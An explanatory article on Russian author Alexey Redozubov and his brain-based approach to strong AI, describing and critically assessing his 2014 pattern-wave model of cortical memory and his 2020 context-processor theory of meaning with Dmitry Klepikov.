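# Alexey Redozubov: career, brain models and work on strong AI

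## Redozubov's career, writing and lectures

Alexey Redozubov (Russian: Алексей Редозубов) is a Russian author and lecturer who has proposed a theory of how the brain processes information and wants to build a thinking machine based on it. He published an early version in 2014 in a paper about waves of activity that cross the brain's surface. By 2020 he and a co-author, Dmitry Klepikov, were writing about meaning. They proposed that the brain tries out a description in many contexts and keeps the interpretation that best fits what is in memory. He also wrote long popular series for Habr, a Russian-language technology site, and recorded lectures for YouTube.

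Little public information is available about his career. Underline, an online library of conference talks, has a speaker page for him that dates from AGI-20, the 2020 conference on artificial general intelligence. Its one-line biography is "Mathematic Neurophysiologist AI researcher and developer", and the affiliation is TrueBrainComputing, a group whose members he and Klepikov thank in their 2020 paper. Neurophysiologists study how the nervous system works, usually by measuring living cells. Redozubov's published work is more theoretical. He runs computer simulations based on other people's anatomical measurements, which is presumably what "mathematic" refers to.

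The author line of the 2014 paper has only his name, with no university or degree. That paper, the speaker page and his introduction to Habr readers contain no information about his education, his employers or any company he founded. It is unclear whether he holds a degree or an academic post in neuroscience.

### Strong AI

In *Brain, meaning and the end of the world*, an article for Habr readers, Redozubov introduces himself as someone working to create strong artificial intelligence. "Strong AI" is his usual term for what English-speaking researchers call artificial general intelligence (AGI). He distinguishes it from AI in the everyday sense, which for him covers any computer activity that imitates human intelligence. Strong AI has to be general in the way human thought is. A program can beat every human at chess, Go or the computer game StarCraft and still not be strong, because its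 superiority is limited to that game.

Redozubov concedes that nobody has an exact definition of strong AI, and he uses the Turing test as the best available. A judge exchanges messages with two hidden partners, a person and a computer, and has to work out which is which. The computer's task is to mislead the judge. If the judge admits that the two are indistinguishable, the computer has reached the level of strong AI.

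This test is an odd measure of his project. It covers only what a machine types, so a program could pass it without resembling a brain at all, whereas Redozubov's theory is about the mechanism inside. If a machine of his passed, that would show that the mechanism is good enough for conversation, but not that the brain uses it. If a rival machine passed using other principles, that would not count against his account of the brain, though it would remove much of the practical reason for wanting one.

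### Neurons, spikes and the cortex

Understanding his theories requires some physiology. Most of what follows is textbook material that Redozubov (2014) sets out in *Pattern-wave model of brain function. Mechanisms of information processing* before adding his own ideas.

A neuron is a nerve cell. Protein pumps in its membrane move charged atoms (ions) across it, so that at rest the inside of the cell is about 70 millivolts below the outside. Branches called dendrites collect incoming signals, and a long fibre called the axon carries the cell's own signal to other cells. An axon meets another neuron at a synapse, where a narrow gap called the synaptic cleft separates the two cells. When an impulse reaches the end of the axon, the ending releases molecules of a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which drift across the gap and bind to receptors on the other side.

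Most receptors in the cleft are ionotropic, meaning that the receptor is itself a channel that opens when the transmitter binds and lets ions through. This flow reduces the voltage across the membrane at an excitatory synapse and increases it at an inhibitory one. The neuron receives thousands of these small changes, which add up. If the total pushes the voltage past a threshold, the cell fires a brief electrical impulse, called a spike, which travels down the axon and starts the same process elsewhere. The cell then needs a short recovery period before it can fire again, which limits how often it can fire.

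Redozubov places great importance on a second family of receptors, called metabotropic, which have no channel of their own. When transmitter binds to one, it sets off a chain of chemical reactions inside the cell, and the effect comes more slowly and can last longer. Some lie outside synapses, where they can pick up the small amounts of transmitter that leak out of the cleft. Physiologists call this leak spillover.

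The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain, a few millimetres thick in humans. Redozubov bases his account of its wiring on counts that Valentino Braitenberg and Almut Schüz made in the mouse. A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains roughly 90,000 neurons and 700 million synapses, or nearly 8,000 synapses per neuron. The dendrites of one cell have a total length of about four millimetres, with a synapse every 0.0005 millimetres, which also gives 8,000. Most of the synapses belong to pyramidal cells, the most common type of cortical neuron, and most of a pyramidal cell's contacts are with neighbours within 0.15 millimetres along the sheet. Two such cells 0.2 to 0.3 millimetres apart have only about a one-in-ten chance of sharing even one synapse. A neuron therefore has many connections within its own neighbourhood and almost no direct connections beyond it. In much of his theoretical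 work, Redozubov tries to explain how the brain manages despite this.

Anatomists also divide the cortex vertically into minicolumns, narrow stacks of roughly a hundred neurons that run through its thickness. Neuroscientists disagree about whether a minicolumn functions as a unit, but the 2020 theory depends on it doing so.

### Why he starts from the brain

In his papers, Redozubov gives a scientific reason for his work on the brain but describes no turning point in his life. He writes at the start of the 2014 paper that perhaps the only thing one can say about the brain with some confidence is that it handles information. He considers it unknown in what form the brain holds information and how it operates on it, whereas both are plain in a computer. He says the two architectures are so different that comparing them explains nothing, though it would be tempting to look for programs and modules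 in the brain too.

He found two existing answers and was content with neither. One is the family of ideas behind artificial neural networks. An artificial neuron takes a set of inputs, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds up the results and responds if the sum is high enough:

$$\sum_i w_i x_i > \theta$$

Here the $x_i$ are the inputs, the $w_i$ the weights and $\theta$ the threshold. Learning consists of adjusting the weights. As this happens, particular neurons come to respond to particular things. The extreme case is the "grandmother neuron", a cell that fires when a person sees their grandmother.

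One of his objections is that if memories are stored in the weights, every new experience changes those weights and so erodes earlier learning. Researchers call this the stability–plasticity dilemma. Redozubov grants that adaptive resonance theory, a design by the American theorist Stephen Grossberg, handles the problem well, but he thinks it resembles real nerve tissue too little.

The other answer is that spiking networks encode information in the intervals between impulses, and the cortex is a medium that passes the rhythm along. Redozubov likes that this fits both the rhythmic activity picked up by scalp electrodes and the waves of activity that experimenters have seen travelling over the cortex. But he judges that such networks had not yet shown a way of processing information that withstands noise, and he dislikes that they describe things with continuous quantities. He wants descriptions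 made from a finite set of discrete signals, each with a meaning. He calls this one of the key points of the cognitive approach and is unwilling to give it up.

The first of these reasons has some force as a criticism of brain science, since a brain keeps old memories while it takes in new ones, and any account of memory has to explain how. The 2014 paper doesn't turn it into a forecast about machines. The paper is about biological accuracy, and it leaves open how much of that accuracy a thinking machine would need. Such a forecast would have done badly, because engineers went on adjusting weights and got remarkably far. Redozubov's own later article names one of the results, OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3. Anyone who sets out to build strong AI from a model of the cortex has to believe that a thinking machine needs a lot of biological accuracy, and the success of artificial networks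 has made that harder to take for granted.

### Articles, programs and lectures

The works with a firm or at least an approximate date are these:

| Date | Work | Form |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | *Pattern-wave model of brain function* | Scientific paper, sole author |
| 2014 | Calculator for the distribution of synaptic traps; simulator of cortex waves | Two computer programs with public code |
| 22 August 2016 | «Логика сознания» (*Logic of Consciousness*) | Habr post, from the series of that name |
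| 2020 | *The meaning of things as a concept of strong AI architecture* | Conference talk, with Klepikov |
| 2020 or later | *Brain, meaning and the end of the world* | Habr article with a video |

The computer-science bibliography dblp lists the 2014 paper under a different title, *Pattern-wave model of brain. Mechanisms of information processing, memory organization*, again with Redozubov as the only author. In the acknowledgment, he thanks Dmitry Shabanov for discussion, joint computer modelling, and help with preparing and translating the text. The English is rough, and readers sometimes have to guess what the Russian said. The reference list includes the two programs but no earlier book or article by Redozubov. In 2017 he published a scientific book chapter.

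Redozubov put both programs on the code-sharing site GitHub under the account name "The-Logic-of-Thinking", which is the English for «Логика мышления», one of his three series on Habr. The name was evidently in use by 2014. The other two series are «Искусственный интеллект как совокупность вопросов» (*Artificial Intelligence as a Set of Questions*) and «Логика сознания». *Some Aspects of Creating Artificial Intelligence and Implementing Transhumanism Ideas*, a Russian academic article, cites a post from «Логика сознания» and dates it 22 August 2016.

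That citation shows that the Habr writing reached some academic readers, but it is little evidence that it persuaded them. According to the article, the working logic of the human mind, including both its conscious and unconscious parts, cannot be formalised mathematically. Redozubov's programme depends on the assumption that it can, and his 2014 paper goes from neurons to formulas to a running simulation.

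«Логика сознания» is also the title of his YouTube lecture course, which has at least 14 parts. The 2020 conference talk was for a more specialised audience. The subject tags on his Underline page include "information waves" and "cluster of receptors", from the 2014 theory, and "context processor" and "meaning of information", from the later one. The tags suggest that he had not dropped the earlier theory when he took up the later one.

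Redozubov's popular work can be very different in tone from his papers. *Brain, meaning and the end of the world* mentions GPT-3, so it must date from 2020 or later. In it, he says that his approach is based on a "contextual-semantic model" of the brain, refers readers to his Habr series and videos for background, and promises recent research so incredible that many will think it insane. The accompanying video discusses how "our ancestors" viewed meaning and what hints they left. He describes the video as a deliberate provocation, meant to arouse curiosity and not to prove anything, and it would be unfair to treat either the video or the papers as evidence for the other.

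## The 2014 model of waves in the cortex

A neuron that learns only by adjusting its synapses has one set of weights, so Redozubov argues that it can recognise only one typical stimulus. He wants each cell to remember many stimuli. The limit applies to single cells, however, and artificial networks overcome it by spreading each memory over many cells.

His other difficulty is how signals get from one part of the brain to another. In a layered artificial network, the state of every neuron may matter, so every state has to reach the next layer. Walter Pitts and Warren McCulloch pointed out in 1947 that the fibre bundles leaving the primary visual cortex are too thin to carry that much information, and Redozubov extends the point to the rest of the brain. He therefore proposes a memory outside the synapses and a signal that stays recognisable when only a small part of it gets through.

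### From leaked transmitter to a wave

The mechanism begins with spillover, the leak of transmitter from a synapse. Outside the synaptic cleft, the transmitter is too dilute to change a neighbouring cell's voltage directly. Redozubov cites a 1998 simulation by Dmitri Rusakov and Dimitri Kullmann in which glutamate, the main excitatory transmitter, could activate receptors about 0.5 micrometres away, roughly the distance to the next synapse. He assumes that the leak matters along one or two micrometres of dendrite. A stretch that short has two to four synapses of its own, but the dendrites of many cells run tangled together, and synapses on neighbouring dendrites may be closer to its surface than its own are. To allow for this, he multiplies by five, a guess he offers as a rough estimate, and gets 10 to 20 sources of leaked transmitter.

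He calls such a spot a synaptic trap. When several neurons around it fire together, their leaks add up, so the local concentration reflects how many fired. The dendrites of one cell pass through thousands of different combinations of neighbours, so he argues that for almost any signal the neighbourhood produces, there should be a suitable spot somewhere along them.

The model places memory in receptor clusters, which are groups of metabotropic receptors on the membrane outside the synapses. Redozubov supposes that a cluster can switch to a sensitive or an insensitive state and stay in it. When half of the signals in a pattern of activity meet at one trap, the cluster there may change state. If it becomes sensitive, the neuron will respond the next time the pattern appears, and if it becomes insensitive, the neuron will not. The synapses need not change. He assumes that each neuron has hundreds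 of thousands of clusters, so one cell could store many patterns.

The response is an endogenous spike, a single impulse caused by the cell's internal chemistry rather than the sum of its synaptic inputs. Neurons fire isolated background spikes, sometimes when their voltage is further from the threshold than usual. Redozubov attributes these spikes to metabotropic receptors, which can amplify a weak signal tens or hundreds of thousands of times. Sensory cells use the same kind of amplification to detect light and smells.

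An endogenous spike releases transmitter too. A compact group of active neurons therefore makes some of its neighbours fire, these form a new pattern for cells further out, and the activity spreads as a wave. Only cells with a suitable trap fire, and the starting pattern determines which ones. Each pattern should then produce a wave front with its own set of active neurons at every place it passes, so the activity immediately around a distant cell would be enough to identify the pattern that started the wave.

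### How well a trap recognises a signal

Redozubov takes his numbers mostly from the mouse measurements. A sphere with a radius of 120 micrometres contains about 650 neurons. About 5,000 of the central cell's synapses are inside it, and multiplying by five again gives 25,000 sources. Each trap has 15 sources, and a signal consists of 10 active neurons, about 1.5% of the 650.

He then treats the dendrites as one long line of sources, each belonging to a random neighbour, and calculates the share of neurons that have at least one trap where a given number of the ten signals meet. The share is 99.6% for three signals, 28.7% for four, 1.6% for five and about 0.1% for six.

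The 1.6% figure looks sound. The chance that a given run of 15 sources includes exactly five active ones is about 2.2 in a million, which gives 0.055 expected hits over 25,000 positions. Neighbouring positions overlap, so hits come in runs of about three, and just under 2% of neurons have at least one hit.

A useful trap must also stay quiet when other signals appear. Redozubov imagines a dictionary of 10,000 random signals and asks how likely it is that at least one of the other 9,999 would also bring K or more active sources to the same trap. His formula, with the numbers filled in, is:

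$$p(K)=\binom{15}{K}\left(\frac{15}{650}\right)^{K}\left(1-\frac{15}{650}\right)^{15-K}$$

$$P(K)=p(K)+p(K+1)+\dots+p(10)$$

$$P_{\text{error}}=1-\bigl(1-P(K)\bigr)^{9999}$$

For K = 5, the fraction 15/650 is 0.0231, and p(5) is 0.0000156. Adding the terms for six to ten gives P(5) = 0.0000162. The error rate is then 1 − (1 − 0.0000162)^9999, or about 0.149, whereas the paper gives 0.0000000189.

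| K | Error rate printed in the paper | Printed formula, recalculated | Same formula with 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.00399 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.0000105 | 0.957 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.0000000189 | 0.149 | 0.015 |
| 6 | 0.0000000000233 | 0.0063 | 0.0003 |

The last column is there because the formula also contains an error. It uses 15 trials, one per source. Ten would be better, because 15/650 is the chance that a given active neuron is among the trap's sources, and a signal has only 10 active neurons. The printed error rates almost exactly match ten trials with a chance of 15/10,000, so the size of the dictionary was probably used by mistake in place of the number of neurons.

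Redozubov concludes that traps start to identify patterns quite clearly at K = 5. The printed formula makes this hard to defend, because about one trap in seven would also respond to some wrong signal. With ten trials, the rate falls to about one in 67, which is tolerable but still about 800,000 times the rate given in the paper. Raising the threshold to six would reduce the errors, but only about 0.1% of neurons would then respond, too few to keep a wave going.

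### Several signals at once

Redozubov compares the trap to a Bloom filter, a compact way for a computer to test whether something belongs to a set. The filter starts as a row of zero bits. Adding an item to the set changes a few particular bits to one. To test for an item, the program looks only at that item's bits. If any is zero, the item is definitely absent. If all are ones, it is probably present, though other items may have turned on the same bits. In the cortex, active neurons correspond to the ones, and several signals can be present together. A trap responds to only a few neurons, so it can still detect its own signal in the mixture.

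Like Bloom filters, traps become less reliable as they fill up. If each signal recruits 1.6% of neurons, each neuron serves about 160 of the 10,000 signals. With one signal present, a trap for a different signal has about 1.5 chances in a million of collecting five active neurons by accident. With three signals present, 30 neurons are active and the chance rises to about 6 in 10,000. With 160 traps per neuron, nearly 9% of neurons then fire by mistake, more than the roughly 5% that fire correctly. At these settings, the scheme can handle a mixture of two signals in one neighbourhood, but not three.

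The wave also has to keep a steady size, so the share of neurons that respond to a pattern must roughly equal the share that produced it. At K = 5 the two are almost the same, 1.6% and 1.5%. But when Redozubov tries 15 active neurons instead of 10, the share that responds rises to 9.8%, so a small surplus of activity would become much larger at the next step. He expects the density of activity to settle at a level set by the properties of the cortex. Judging by his own figures, though, it would probably keep growing unless something else limited it, such as inhibition or clusters that had learned to stay silent.

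### The simulation

Redozubov tested the wave idea on a flat rectangular grid with one neuron at each point. A neuron can detect activity only within a fixed distance, the tracking radius. The program runs in steps:

1. A compact pattern of neurons switches on and stays on.
2. Each quiet neuron counts the active neurons within its tracking radius. If there are enough, it fires once with a small fixed probability.
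3. Whether or not it fires, it stores the list of neighbours that were active. The list goes into a collection called M+ if it fired and M− if it did not.
4. Neurons that fired switch off and enter a relaxation period, during which they cannot respond to a remembered pattern. Cells further out detect the new activity and repeat steps 2 and 3, so a ragged ring moves outwards.
5. After the relaxation period a new wave starts. A neuron now fires if enough members of any list in M+ are active, and a match with a list in M− stops it from firing at random.

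The first wave from a starting pattern is random, but later waves from that pattern repeat it. A different starting pattern produces a different wave. If each signal uses few enough neurons, two waves can pass through each other and keep their patterns. With more signals, false matches multiply until the whole sheet is firing, which Redozubov compares to an epileptic attack.

His pictures show that cells with only local connections can record a wave and replay it, which is less surprising given that every cell stores the activity it detected and whether it fired. The program leaves out the transmitter, traps and receptor clusters that are supposed to make this possible. Instead, each neuron keeps exact lists, with no stated limit on their number. A fixed probability of firing replaces the chance of having a suitable trap, so the first wave cannot grow out of control in the way his parameter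 table suggests.

Redozubov says the information capacity is high and the results are stable over a wide range of parameters, but he gives no figures for either. He does not measure how many patterns a sheet can store, how often a cell fails to distinguish two waves, or how much noise a wave can withstand. He also says in his overview that such networks achieve generalisation, associative memory and reinforcement learning, but the paper has no experiments on any of them.

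### Sending a signal to another area

To model how signals pass between cortical areas, Redozubov simulates two sheets of cortex and copies the activity of a small patch in one to a small patch in the other. He calls this link a wavefront tunnel. When a wave crosses the first patch, a fragment of it appears in the second sheet and starts a new wave there. The same fragment always starts the same wave, so the new wave identifies the original signal even though the second sheet receives only part of it.

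The fibres may arrive in a scrambled order, and some may be missing, as long as the connection stays the same over time. Redozubov estimates that about a thousand fibres would be enough to link two areas, and that a square millimetre of cortex could have several tens of tunnels, each about 200 micrometres across. He makes an exception for the senses. The optic nerve preserves the spatial arrangement of signals from the eye, and he assumes that the first cortical areas turn this "analog" picture into a finite set of signals, each with a meaning. Information would travel as waves only after this conversion.

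This is a simple answer to Pitts and McCulloch's problem, and I think it is the best idea in the paper. One drawback is that the codes are random, so a wave can identify a concept but carries no information about which other concepts are similar. Redozubov goes further and suggests that a neuron could follow what is happening throughout the brain by monitoring only its own surroundings, much as each piece of a hologram contains the whole image. But waves from many areas would then have to overlap in every neighbourhood, and with his parameters even three signals are too many.

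### Evidence for the biology

Spillover certainly happens. A synapse releases several thousand glutamate molecules, and at most one or two hundred bind to receptors or transporters in the cleft, according to *Glutamate–Transporter Unbinding in Probabilistic Synaptic Environment Facilitates Activation of Distant NMDA Receptors*. Glial cells, the brain's support cells, take up much of the rest, but they surround many synapses only partly. *Afferent convergence to a shared population of interneuron AMPA receptors* describes the role of spillover as still under debate.

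The model works only if a leak is large enough to have an effect a micrometre or two away. *Extracellular space diffusion modelling identifies distinct functional advantages of glutamatergic and GABAergic* (Gimenez, Shakya and colleagues, 2026) simulates glutamate spreading through detailed images of living mouse brain tissue. About two micrometres from the source, the concentration was more than 100 times lower at one neighbouring synapse, and more than 10 times lower at another, than in a model that averaged out the tissue's structure. At one micrometre it reached 0.22 millimolar. Metabotropic glutamate receptors respond at roughly 0.5 to 2 millimolar, so three or more simultaneous leaks at that distance might just activate one, and a trap is supposed to respond to several leaks in this way. But the simulation covers only a few synapses and leaves out uptake and binding, which would lower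 the concentration.

Savtchenko and Rusakov (2022), in *Increased Extrasynaptic Glutamate Escape in Stochastically Shaped Probabilistic Synaptic Environment*, did include uptake and found that irregular tissue lets more glutamate escape. The range of the leak therefore remains unsettled. The work by Gimenez and colleagues is harder to reconcile with Redozubov's explanation of dendritic spines, the small protrusions that carry about 75% of synapses. He suggests that spines mix the synapses of different cells so that their leaks reach one another's dendrites. In the simulation, spines helped clear glutamate and kept neighbouring synapses separate.

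Redozubov takes his account of the receptor clusters from a 2007 book by A. N. Radchenko. In Radchenko's hypothesis, metabotropic receptors join in pairs and then in larger groups, which behave like a charged capacitor with plates on springs. A change in the cell's voltage either pulls the ends of the receptors into the membrane, which makes them less sensitive, or pushes them out, which makes them more sensitive. Transmitter can also change the receptors' shape, and the change may last after the transmitter has gone. Redozubov admits that nobody can yet reliably describe how such clusters change state, and he lists what he needs as assumptions, including a mechanism that makes the changes permanent.

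Scheefhals, Westra and MacGillavry (2023) provide independent evidence that clusters exist. In *mGluR5 is transiently confined in perisynaptic nanodomains to shape synaptic function*, they tracked one type of metabotropic receptor in hippocampal neurons and found it in clusters roughly 115 by 83 nanometres, mostly in a narrow ring around the synapse. About two thirds of the tracked receptors were immobile, and many of the others paused in small zones for an average of 0.85 seconds. The experiment did not look for stored states. A cluster might outlast its individual receptors, but a lasting memory would need something to preserve the cluster's state as receptors came and went.

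Timing is another problem. Metabotropic receptors are slow, and Scheefhals and colleagues explain that models predict they also need rapid or repeated transmitter release. The review *Metabotropic Glutamate Receptor–Dependent Synaptic Plasticity in Age‐Related Neurodegenerative Disorders* likewise treats them as detectors of sustained activity. Redozubov's wave, however, depends on single spikes, each setting off the next. The real waves he cites, from optical recordings of rat cortex, complete a cycle in 84 milliseconds. The recordings confirm that waves cross the cortex, but they cannot show whether each wave has a unique front because they cannot pick out individual neurons.

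Other researchers have also proposed memories outside the usual synaptic weights. In *Clusters of cooperative ion channels*, Pfeiffer, Egorov and colleagues (2020) showed mathematically that spiking could switch on clusters of ion channels and a strong voltage change in the opposite direction could switch them off. This resembles Radchenko's voltage switch but concerns different molecules and short-term memory. The commentary *Off the beaten track* describes a hypothesis by Kjell Fuxe and colleagues that long-lived receptor complexes carry long-term memories. These proposals make the general idea seem less eccentric, but neither paper tests whether a cluster can store the firing pattern of the cells around it, the step Redozubov's theory most needs.

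### The 2017 chapter

Redozubov's 2014 comparison with a hologram meant that any patch of cortex could read passing waves. In his 2017 book chapter, he extended it by proposing that every cortical minicolumn has a complete copy of the memory of its cortical zone. Each minicolumn encodes new information in its own way, which he treats as considering it in a particular context, and uses its copy of the memory to determine how well that context fits. This gives the many copies a purpose but makes the storage problem harder, because a minicolumn has only about a hundred neurons, compared with 650 in the neighbourhood he used for his 2014 calculations.

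## The model of meaning and context, published with Dmitry Klepikov

In 2020 Redozubov turned his idea of minicolumns checking their memories into a general account of meaning. He and Dmitry Klepikov set it out in *The Meaning of Things as a Concept in a Strong AI Architecture*, which Goertzel, Panov and colleagues (2020) included in *Artificial General Intelligence*, the proceedings of that year's AGI conference. The talk took place on 24 June during the online part of the meeting, according to Underline (2020). The paper is an eleven-page statement of principles with no experiments.

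The paper doesn't separate Klepikov's contribution from Redozubov's. The two men thank "our colleagues from TrueBrainComputing", which suggests that Klepikov also belonged to the group, but they name none of its other members. The paper ends by proposing to build strong AI on its principles and cites the group's website. It is unclear whether TrueBrainComputing was a company or an informal team, or what Klepikov's professional background was.

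Redozubov later treated the subject more formally in «Формализация смысла», a three-part series published in 2021 in the Russian journal «Онтология проектирования» (*Ontology of Designing*).

### Against defining things by their features

People usually define a concept by listing its characteristic features. According to *Formalization of the meaning. Part 1*, the basic concepts of mathematics and many in philosophy rest on such definitions, as do numerous attempts to create strong AI. But a thing also seems to have an essence that no list of its outward signs captures, a difficulty the 2020 paper traces back to Socrates, Plato and Aristotle. Redozubov offers the deliberately provocative video about "our ancestors" as a development of this topic.

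The letters O and Q, which differ only by a small tail, illustrate Redozubov's concern. A program that reduces each image to its main features might discard the tail and then be unable to tell the letters apart. In ordinary life almost any detail may turn out to be decisive, so none is safe to discard. But keeping every detail leads to a combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possible combinations grows far beyond what anyone could list or learn.

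This is a good argument against a list of features fixed in advance. It is weaker against a trained network, which can learn to keep the tail of the Q because confusing O with Q counts as an error during training. Redozubov's alternative also has to deal with the tail, because it compares descriptions with memory and its similarity measure must treat a small difference as important in some cases and ignore it in others.

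Redozubov replaces the list with a context, which he describes as a point of view that belongs to a concept. From that point of view, the description of the world changes according to rules. For example, if someone says "lovely weather" in a storm, the literal reading makes no sense. The context of sarcasm reverses the judgement to "awful weather", which fits what the listener knows. In his scheme, the criterion for sarcasm is that this context yields an adequate interpretation, so no list of the features of sarcastic remarks is necessary.

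### Finding the right context

Redozubov and Klepikov start from the claim that raw information has no meaning. A sentence or an image acquires one only when something transforms it into other terms. If I is the incoming description, context number N turns it into an interpretation:

$$I'_N=\mathrm{Context}_N(I)$$

The minicolumns all process the same input at the same time, each applying its own context. Each then checks its interpretation against memory. If an interpretation matches well, its context is probably the right one and the interpretation is the meaning. Redozubov and Klepikov call each of these minicolumns a context processor and the whole collection of contexts in a zone of the cortex a space of contexts.

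A simple cipher works as an illustration, though it is not the authors' own. Suppose the input is the coded word KHOOR, and that 26 processors each move every letter back through the alphabet by a different number of places, from 0 to 25. All of them have the same memory of English words. The first few produce the following:

| Places moved back | Interpretation | In memory? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | KHOOR | No |
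| 1 | JGNNQ | No |
| 2 | IFMMP | No |
| 3 | HELLO | Yes |
| 4 | GDKKN | No |

Only the processor with a shift of three finds a word, so its response identifies both the word and the rule used to hide it.

Some inputs have more than one reading. FROG is already a word, but a shift of three turns it into COLD. In these cases, Redozubov and Klepikov suggest choosing a reading at random, weighted by probability. In practice, a listener would use the surrounding words, which is equivalent to giving the processors a longer input.

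Longer inputs become essential as the number of contexts grows. There are about 11.9 million possible strings of five letters. If memory holds 10,000 five-letter words, a random string has roughly a 1 in 1,200 chance of being one of them, so 25 wrong shifts will produce an accidental word only about 2% of the time. Redozubov and Klepikov write of a million contexts. A million unrelated rules applied to a five-letter input would produce about 840 accidental words, and the correct one would be lost among them. The model therefore needs rich descriptions and a strict standard for what counts as a match, but the paper doesn't specify either.

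Redozubov and Klepikov compare their model to Alan Turing's work on Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War. They say that each processor testing a key had to determine on its own whether the expected words had appeared, and they give every minicolumn its own memory for the same reason. The comparison is a little loose, since Turing's machines looked for settings consistent with a guessed piece of the message and did not search a vocabulary. A minicolumn has to check against everything stored in its zone's memory, which is harder.

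The scheme's advantage is that it learns things and transformations separately. For 10,000 words, it needs to store only the words and 26 rules, whereas a system that memorised every word under every shift would need 260,000 entries. It can also recognise a familiar word in a new form. Once HELLO is in the shared memory, the processor with a shift of seven will recognise OLSSV the first time it appears. Redozubov and Klepikov consider it the genius of the brain's approach that a person who has met something in one context can recognise it in the others.

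Redozubov and Klepikov partly credit discrete descriptions with avoiding the combinatorial explosion, arguing that continuous quantities allow infinitely many combinations. That seems mistaken, since chess is discrete and still has far too many positions to list. The saving comes from the shared memory, and it shrinks when several kinds of change happen together. If an object can appear in 100 positions, at 20 sizes and at 36 angles, there are 72,000 contexts, and 20 kinds of lighting raise the total to 1.44 million. A chain of cortical zones that each undid one kind of change would need far fewer contexts. Redozubov and Klepikov say that the explosion has to be fought "at every stage", which may be what they have in mind, but they don't work out such a chain.

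The paper extends discreteness to cosmology. It cites one of Redozubov's lectures for the suggestion that universes evolve, and that ours acquired the laws of quantum mechanics because they make the world finite and therefore computable. The account of minicolumns does not depend on this suggestion.

### Learning a context

In the cipher, someone has to supply the 26 rules, but a brain must find its own. Redozubov and Klepikov explain how by comparison with convolutional networks, the artificial networks that engineers long favoured for images. Such a network applies one small set of weights to every part of a picture, so it can learn a shape in one corner and recognise it in another. Engineers can build this in because they already know that moving a shape doesn't change what it is. Redozubov and Klepikov want a system that discovers this by observation.

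Their example is the microsaccade, a tiny, very fast eye movement that gives the brain two images of almost the same scene, one slightly displaced from the other. The superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain, sends a signal that encodes the movement, and the brain can use this signal as a label. After many movements, it can work out a context for each label, which is the rule that turns the first image into the second.

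The cipher shows why this could be quick. A learner that sees KHOOR and HELLO together, with the label "three", can see what happens to K, H, O and R. A few more pairs cover the rest of the alphabet, and the learner can then apply the rule to words that were not in the examples.

Redozubov and Klepikov extend the method to sound and all other kinds of information. The brain observes how descriptions change when some phenomenon is present and learns the rule of the change. The model has a gap here, because the brain knows that an eye movement has caused a shift, having commanded the movement itself, but has no such signal for sarcasm. According to *Formalization of the meaning. Part 1*, the brain can tell that a phenomenon is present by finding an adequate interpretation in its context. But to learn that context in the first place, it must already know when the phenomenon is present. It therefore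 needs some other signal, perhaps another person's reaction or a teacher's correction. That is plausible enough for a child learning language, but it is a different kind of learning from the eye-movement example and probably much slower.

### A full memory in every minicolumn

The paper keeps the 2017 chapter's idea that every minicolumn holds a full copy of memory, and puts the number of copies in a cortical zone at about a million. The authors compare this to a blockchain, a record-keeping system in which every computer in a network keeps the complete record. They call the memory active because the zone presents a description to all the minicolumns and any that recognise it respond, whereas a computer looks up data by its address.

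As evidence, Redozubov and Klepikov cite Karl Lashley's failure to find the part of the brain that holds memories, and they say that patients usually keep their memories even after strokes that affect large areas. The second claim is too broad, since strokes can seriously damage memory. Both observations would also fit a system that spreads each memory thinly over many cells. Artificial networks do this, and they too can lose some units without losing any single item.

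The amount of storage is a bigger problem. Redozubov and Klepikov say their model shows that the hundred neurons of a minicolumn can store about one gigabyte. They think that is enough because the brain keeps descriptions of events and reconstructs the images, and they estimate that a very detailed diary of a whole life would fill three thousand books. A gigabyte of plain text is about three thousand short novels, so the two figures are consistent.

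They are much harder to reconcile with the receptor clusters that are supposed to store the information. Even with a million of the 2014 model's two-state clusters per neuron, more than Redozubov assumed there, a minicolumn would have 100 million clusters, which can store 12.5 megabytes, or one eightieth of a gigabyte. In the 2020 version, the clusters form while a memory is being made and respond to a particular chemical code, so one cluster might carry more than a single bit. Each would have to carry at least 80 bits to reach a gigabyte, and the paper has no calculation showing that it could.

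The copies also have to stay the same. When one minicolumn finds the correct interpretation, the other million have to store it too, or they won't recognise the same thing later in their own contexts. In the model, the hippocampus, a curved structure deep in each side of the brain, helps with this by generating keys that spread through the cortex and become attached to memories. A memory's content comes from the senses, while its key carries coded labels for the time, place and other circumstances.

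There is decent evidence that the hippocampus does something like this. The paper cites William Scoville and Brenda Milner's 1957 report on patients who lost recent memory after damage to the hippocampus on both sides, as well as later recordings of hippocampal cells that respond to particular places and times. If the hippocampus makes the keys, damage to it should prevent new memories and leave many old ones usable. But damage would have the same effect if the hippocampus stored recent events itself until the cortex had learned them. None of this evidence helps establish whether the keys reach a million identical memories.

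### Choosing an action

Redozubov and Klepikov use the same machinery to explain behaviour. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, becomes difficult when there are too many combinations of situation and action to try. Their solution is to let each minicolumn represent a possible action. It takes a description of the current situation, S, and predicts the situation that would follow. A further component, the critic, compares each prediction with memory and gives it a value, V. The brain then takes the action with the highest value:

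$$S'_N=\mathrm{Model}_N(S),\qquad N^{*}=\arg\max_N V_N(S'_N)$$

To allow for exploration, it can instead choose at random, with higher-valued actions more likely to be chosen. Redozubov and Klepikov treat thinking as the same process, in which a thought is an action that changes the person's picture of the world without moving any muscles.

When a person crosses a road, for example, some minicolumns would predict the result of stepping out and others the result of waiting. The critic would select the prediction that resembles past experience of getting across safely, so the person would not be following a stored rule such as "if a car is near, wait". This would explain how people act well in unfamiliar situations. The approach isn't specific to the brain, since engineers had been pairing predictive models with critics for decades, and the paper cites a 1997 article on "adaptive critic designs".

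The scheme as Redozubov and Klepikov describe it also looks only one step ahead, but most plans are sequences. With 20 possible actions at each step, there are 3.2 million five-step plans, more than the minicolumns in a zone could represent individually. They also say that a theory of emotions and explanations of love and humour follow from their approach, but they don't give any of these.

### Do minicolumns compute anything?

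The model depends on the minicolumn being a processor, and neuroscientists dispute that it has any function of its own. The vertical stacks of neurons exist, but they could be left over from how the cortex grows, since new neurons migrate into it along shared fibres. A neuron also receives much of its input from outside its own stack, so it is hard to tell where one independent processor would end and the next begin.

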